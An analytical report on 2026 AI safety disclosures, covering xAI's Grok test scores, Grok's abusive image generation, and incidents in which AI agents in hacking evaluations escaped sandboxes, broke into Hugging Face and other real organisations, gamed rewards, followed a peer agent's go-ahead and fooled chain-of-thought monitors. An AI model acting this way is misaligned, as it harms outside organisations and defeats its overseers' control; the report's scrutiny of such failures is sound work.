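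An average also gives every answer equal weight. A model could refuse 19 questions whose answers are in textbooks but answer the one about the step where most amateurs fail.

The MASK limit is much looser, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, which seems right. MASK measures whether a model will say something false when someone pushes it to. A model that secretly sabotaged its developer's work without anyone pushing it to could still do well on the test.

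xAI applied the limit oddly from the start. Six days after publishing it, the company released a card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. According to the same post, xAI wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The critic replied that the framework made no exception for coding models, and wondered why agentic coding should fall outside a test for loss of control. xAI itself notes in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that people can use the model for general chat. The critic also complained that xAI didn't say whether it had met the limit of 1 in 20.

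### Good refusals in chat, worse behaviour as an agent

In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model posed a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. Two months later, in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI again measured refusals with its set of single requests, which can't reveal the weakness to longer attacks that Cisco found in Grok 4.1 Fast.

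xAI also described the input filters around Grok 4.1. They reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trained them on a mix of invented requests and real traffic, and used Grok to generate attacks against them.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, shows how little a chat refusal score can say about an agent. The model violated the policy in about 0% of plain harmful requests and in 1% or 2% of jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the violation rate was 30%. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, 33% of attacks succeeded. For the bank's agent, the AgentDojo result would matter far more than the near-perfect refusals.

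### The Grok 4.6 card

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, is much more detailed than its predecessors. xAI revised it five days later, correcting results on hacking, self-harm and MASK, among others. The table gives the revised results for the main safety tests.

| Test | What the percentage shows | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Correct answers on virology lab problems | 65.5% | 67.4% |
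| WMDP-Cyber | Correct answers on knowledge useful for hacking | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| CyberGym | Known software flaws reproduced | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Score for exploiting flaws in web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| HackerBench | Harmful or dual-use hacking requests fulfilled | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| BioUseBench | Most severe dual-use biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Biological weapons requests | Dangerous requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
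| Standard jailbreaks | Attacks that worked | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | Attacks that worked | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long jailbreaks | Attacks that worked | Not reported | 1.0% |
| Child safety | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | Unsafe or unsupportive answers | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| MASK-Rectified | Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned to please the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

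Grok 4.6 refused weapons requests more reliably than Grok 4.5. It did slightly worse on StrongREJECT, self-harm, honesty and sycophancy, though its failure rates are still low. xAI doesn't say how many questions it used, so some of the changes may be noise.

The biology results are harder to accept. xAI writes that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". FAIF is xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, but the version in force contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is about three times the human expert baseline and more than twice OpenAI's threshold. Developers run the test differently, but a score that high gives little reason to think Grok lacks dangerous knowledge, so its safety depends mainly on whether its refusals and filters work.

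xAI also concludes that the model gives limited help to "an already-trained actor". Novices are a separate worry, and they are the people OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns.

xAI now tests honesty with MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is sensible, since obvious role-play doesn't deceive anyone. But it means the 1.90% score can't be compared with the old limit of 50%, a problem xAI could have avoided by publishing the score under both methods. It also leaves the grader to decide what counts as obvious.

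The card reports no test of prompt injection, the weakness that Grok 4.20 showed in April, and none that corresponds to AgentHarm. The omission matters more now because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agents than as a chatbot. The card also reports no test of harmful manipulation, although the framework lists it as one of four main risk areas. It includes no tests for sabotage or for evaluation awareness, a problem that xAI has acknowledged since August 2025.

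xAI treats the automation of AI research mostly as a selling point. It describes how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster. The model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, three of which xAI now uses. The gains were small, at most about 3%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all track this kind of ability as a possible danger.

xAI says in the card that Grok 4.6 isn't meant to make high-stakes financial decisions without suitable human oversight. It also says that its runtime filters operate on "some deployment surfaces" but doesn't list them, so the bank can't tell from the card whether the filters would screen its agent's traffic. A bank that buys access through Google's cloud sees even less at first, because Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page lists regions and usage limits and refers readers to the model card.

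### xAI's case for its approach

xAI's argument for filters starts from the attacker. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to get through several difficult steps, so blocking help with those steps should stop most of the harm, however much the model knows about biology. Narrow filters also leave ordinary biology alone. xAI combines them with refusal training and system instructions, so that one failure need not be enough.

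In its account of Grok 4.6's biological safeguards, xAI argues that a model that refuses routine work makes it harder for doctors and researchers to detect outbreaks early. It rates this risk "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". That seems too strong as a general rule, because an engineered epidemic could harm far more people than a delayed diagnosis. But the point about outbreak detection is fair, and overly broad safeguards do harm people.

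There is some outside evidence that xAI has balanced safety and helpfulness well in biology. LatchBio, a biology software company, tests whether models refuse disguised dangerous tasks while still helping with legitimate research that looks similar. The version of Grok 4.6 that xAI was serving at the time had the best combined score of any model LatchBio had tested, and was a significant improvement on versions it had tested earlier. The change is good for safety, but builders may find that a model behaves differently from when they last tested it.

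The HackerBench comparison is less persuasive because xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused no harmless ones. But a rival model deliberately designed to help defenders with dual-use work would score worse on this test. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and says they confirmed its findings on hacking ability, but it doesn't name them.

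In another edition of the Grok 4.5 model card, xAI promises never to switch users to a different model without telling them. Companies that build on Grok have reason to like this, though Anthropic's rerouting of cybersecurity tasks to an older model may be safer.

xAI also points to its presence on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can see Grok's public answers. In both 2025 frameworks, it argued that this allowed it to notice problems and respond quickly.

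### The sexualised images of winter 2025-26

In summer 2025, Grok gained a "spicy mode" that could produce pornography. 444's *Két amerikai tagállam beperelte Musk cégét* (2026), a Hungarian report that cites Reuters, covers two US states' allegations about Grok. They say users could upload a few photos of a person and get sexual images or videos. Virginia alleges that more than 20,000 Grok images sexualising children appeared on X in December 2025 and January 2026. Virginia also says the filters were inconsistent and that users could easily avoid the words that triggered them.

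Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had already rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable". Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 22 January, criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation. Unlike the evaluations in xAI's cards, the assessment covered the finished products, which were Grok's app, its website and its account on X.

xAI's published tests covered part of the problem. Child sexual abuse material came first in the list of crimes that Grok 4 Fast was supposed to refuse to help with, and Grok 4.1's filters covered it too. But as xAI describes them, the refusal tests put requests to a language model and graded whether it helped. They don't show what an image tool will do with a photo of a real child and a request that avoids the obvious words. Grok 4.6's perfect score on child safety has the same limitation, because that model produces only text.

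The August 2025 version of xAI's framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI adopted a threshold from California law of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of abusive images can do terrible harm and still fall far short of both thresholds. xAI published the December version during the months that Virginia's lawsuit covers.

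The episode also counts against xAI's argument that public scrutiny on X would help it react quickly. If Virginia's figure is even roughly right, the images accumulated there for weeks. The episode is weaker evidence against the biology filters, which may work quite differently from those on an image generator, but it shows why outsiders should test a filter before anyone relies on it.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX on 1 December. New Mexico alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Diario UNO's *Qué es Grok, el modelo en la mira de las autoridades* reports that New York's City Council had also issued subpoenas, and that local legislators proposed compulsory audits and a ban on releasing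 models that fail safety tests.

SpaceX said in response to the November lawsuits that it had strengthened its filtering of such prompts and was helping the police find the people responsible. The June framework doesn't include sexual images among its main areas of risk, although it allows for other areas. A company that wants to offer image editing with Grok would have to test for this abuse itself.

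## Test incidents and unreleased models, and when outsiders were told

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations while their developers were testing how well they could hack. Some of the organisations didn't know about the breach until the developer contacted them. The table lists the main dates for the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victims | When the public learned |
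|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By the time of the public report | September |

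Once OpenAI and Anthropic understood what their models had done, they told outsiders fairly quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of the first three breaches and three more to publish. Most of the delay came earlier, while staff hadn't read or hadn't understood the logs that contained the evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

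Hugging Face runs a platform where developers and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model available only to its staff. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and looked for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

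OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone, but they shared discoveries on an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking because they had read about the test online and thought the grader would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

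A few agents called the activity unethical and withdrew. Another had doubts about attacking a real company but dropped them when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go ahead. This matters to any bank whose agent exchanges messages with other companies' agents.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol, so builders using that model learned promptly that it had taken part. A week later, OpenAI added that the other model was a prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It published its full technical report on 26 August.

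That report also covers a separate test on 19 July, in which agents running on another unreleased model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. In its September post on Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI wrote that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. That is accurate, but builders who read only that post would not have learned about the related model.

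### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI could have acted weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It says the leaders handling the incident didn't know the message board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

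Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, after its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

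OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. Outsiders have little evidence about those signs besides OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period starts after the sighting in May, the decision in June and the repair in early July.

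### The breaches by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that all three happened in environments that Irregular built. The models had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

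Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that system's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

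Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July had noticed the breaches. Anthropic might not have noticed them either if OpenAI had said nothing. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas wrote in a letter to Anthropic, published by his office, that nothing in the company's reply to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

Anthropic found the three incidents on the date of the Opus 5 card, which rated misalignment risk "very low". Anthropic could hardly have assessed the breaches within hours, but anyone choosing a model that week was relying on a rating that would soon change.

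### Anthropic's second account

In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

Anthropic's researchers had tested the explanation by editing the evidence in the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then rerunning Mythos 5 from points in that transcript. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the breaches to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

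In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model stopped its attack. When researchers reran that model, it kept attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic also said in September, but not in July, that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked.

The September assessment is more useful to a builder because it covers a model then on sale. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

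Anthropic had missed the January breach because its first search overlooked a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cyber tests, and found nothing else as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

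### Google, Meta and other cases

Google's and Meta's cases also came from tests run with Irregular. By 10 August, Meta had reported behaviour similar to OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies. When several developers use the same contractor, a mistake in its test environments can affect all of them.

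In a case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, notice came months after the event.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a serious incident of its own on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5.

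### Why the tests were dangerous

As in other capability tests, the developers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals of hacking requests and turned off the classifiers that normally stop such work. The Claude models still had their ordinary safety training, but not the external safeguards. In both cases, keeping the model away from other people's computers depended mostly on the test environment.

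Hacking tests put unusual pressure on that environment. They reward a model for persistence and for finding routes nobody anticipated, and testers run them thousands of times. Unsolvable tasks add to the pressure, because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed may start looking elsewhere. The Claude runs involved in the breaches each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching them live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

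Both companies say their released products are better protected. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a company that builds on the models with its own instructions and software can't assume the same reduction.

Anthropic tested three kinds of protection against the July incidents. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads chains of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A company that uses one model to supervise another could have the same problem.

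The incidents also raise doubts about what published safety tests represent. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argues that the evaluations companies publish may not reflect where the models have actually been used. System cards mostly describe the model that customers will get, but staff may already have run an earlier version with fewer protections.

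### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym and locked away the research model that had led the attack. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have changed the decision of 27 June. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

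Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026). During the pause it built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside groups that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The groups should seal the environment and check it before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the model throughout. The prompt should tell the model that it must not use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model may conclude that whatever it has found isn't real.

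These rules don't bind ordinary customers, but the bank could borrow several of them when it tests its agent. If it tells the agent that all the accounts are fictional but leaves a connection to the real payment system open, it makes the same mistake Anthropic and Irregular made.

Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding small cheats can lead to much worse behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the full explanation.

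The same post, published on 31 August, disclosed two older problems. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Customers couldn't have done much with these details in April, but outside researchers would have had a reason to look for reckless behaviour before the summer.

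The new controls have not ended the problem. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months.

### Models that nobody outside could use

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. Companies waiting to build on it knew to keep using an older model, but it would have been more useful to know whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had a milder form of whatever problem the tests had found. Builders usually learn what tests showed from the system card published with a release, so they lose that source when a model is shelved.

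In its August Risk Report, Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation that also covered Models 3 and 4. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate is rough because it comes from interviews and informal polls.

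METR's other finding concerns Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is met when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In September, the Opus 5.5 card had reported no sustained doubling. Both can be true, because benchmark scores are only one measure of progress and "most" of a near-doubling is less than a doubling. But METR's estimate puts Anthropic much closer to the threshold than a reader of the card would probably have guessed.

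NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report from the company.

On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources claimed that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations designed to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had at times been unable to keep the systems under control. Some staff wanted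 to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had also delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

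The report is hard to dismiss because of the number of sources, and the claim about hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI had already published about Astra. But the accounts are anonymous and include no test results, so developers can't use them to judge how likely a particular model is to misbehave.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models. The prototype that led the attack was never for sale, and no system card would have warned Hugging Face about it.

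## Restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities

Builders sometimes learn of a test result because the developer won't sell them the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI and Google now run similar programmes for their strongest cyber models.

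### What Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team first tested Claude Mythos Preview on benchmarks it already used. One asks a model to write exploits for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another benchmark, the model tries to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the team grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

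The team also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities, so that it couldn't rely on remembered answers. The team put each program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and important.

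One 27-year-old bug was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It didn't check where a reported range began, which was usually harmless. But an attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat it as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap in its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

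The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed.

Anthropic worried more about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks than about its skill at finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons for withholding the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. The model couldn't exploit every flaw it found, though. For example, it found one in the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

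The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence of what the model can do. The institute built a simulated company network that can be taken over in a 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

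The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview initially failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, but had completed both simulations by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

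### Project Glasswing

Anthropic calls its restricted release Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

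The partners received the model and exchanged methods for using it. They and Anthropic also developed tools for mapping a codebase, dividing the search for flaws among agents and sorting the results. Anthropic later offered these tools to other qualifying security teams. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic began letting partners share their findings more broadly, including with regulators and open-source maintainers. Companies outside the project got general advice, such as installing updates faster and keeping thorough logs.

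After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

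### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and exploit research, and gives access to models that OpenAI trained for that work.

At launch, Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusal training in place. OpenAI tested the effect with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, completed 95.0%.

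A security team may still be better off with the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber capabilities to more defenders through Blue, but as of late November, approval for Blue alone didn't remove Astra's standard safeguards. OpenAI says on its Daybreak help page that it assesses each applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider security community. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access.

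Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which combines Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, also from Google, states that the cyber version has more permissive safeguards than 3.8 Flash. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had announced a similar pilot for an earlier version.

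According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks the security history and ethical record of each organisation that applies for access. Successful applicants may give access only to their own security teams and must track how those teams use it.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get | What remains off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations Anthropic selects because many others depend on their software, if they meet its security requirements | Claude Mythos Preview | Free sharing of findings at first, though Anthropic has since relaxed this |
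| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals doing legitimate work | Anthropic's models without some of their cyber safeguards | Whatever the remaining safeguards block |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; any customer-facing use |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations that pass a separate review | Fewer refusals on the Astra models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Some higher-risk requests; GPT-6 Cyber without further approval; any customer-facing use |
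| Fairwind | Governments and other high-priority defenders that pass background checks | Google's cyber models and CodeMender | Work outside defence and academic research; sharing or reselling access |

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology with its GPT-Rosalind series, which includes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) limits that model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with beneficial projects and strong security. Businesses and US university labs can apply, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says a subscription doesn't include access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also invites trusted developers to build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

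### What an ordinary builder gets

A builder outside these programmes gets a model that refuses more security work and may interrupt other work. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to security. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants. The warning didn't include an error rate, so a builder has to find out how often its own tasks are interrupted. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic's fallback from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 still returns an answer, but from a weaker model.

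Published scores can mislead builders about what they are buying. OpenAI noted beside some of Astra's exploit results that they reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the version customers get by default. Similarly, Patience (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that when OpenAI compared its model with Anthropic's, the Claude scores for some tests came from Mythos, which Patience describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer classifiers active. A builder that relied on these scores could be comparing two products it isn't allowed to use.

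### One security request from start to finish

Suppose the bank's security team has installed the fix for CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The flaw lets an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The team now wants a working exploit to try on a private copy of the website. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests making a very similar request to check that a customer's access works.

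With standard safeguards, the model may decline to write the exploit and instead offer a tool that checks for the flaw, which would be enough for many teams.

If the bank still wants the exploit, it fills in a form, and Persona, a verification company, checks that the business is genuine. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides whether the bank qualifies for Blue, Red or both. After approval, an owner of the bank's API account must turn on access for a separate internal project. The team must use that project's key, choose an approved model and ask for Daybreak access in the request. Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards stay on with GPT-6.2 Astra unless the bank also has Red.

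If everything works, the model writes an exploit that succeeds against the vulnerable version of the software and fails against the patched one, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this. If the model refuses, someone may have set up the project incorrectly, or the request may be prohibited even for approved users. The team would have to check its settings to find out which.

The bank can use the exploit to test its repairs, but it can't give its customer-facing agent the same ability, because OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak. A company must join a separate partner programme to sell a security product with these capabilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of companies that could take part.

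### How many flaws were found and fixed

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of what it finds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated its figures on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
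| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had reported about 13% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those. Both reporting and patching are limited by how fast people can work. Outside security firms reproduce a flaw and write it up, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 other reports without that check.

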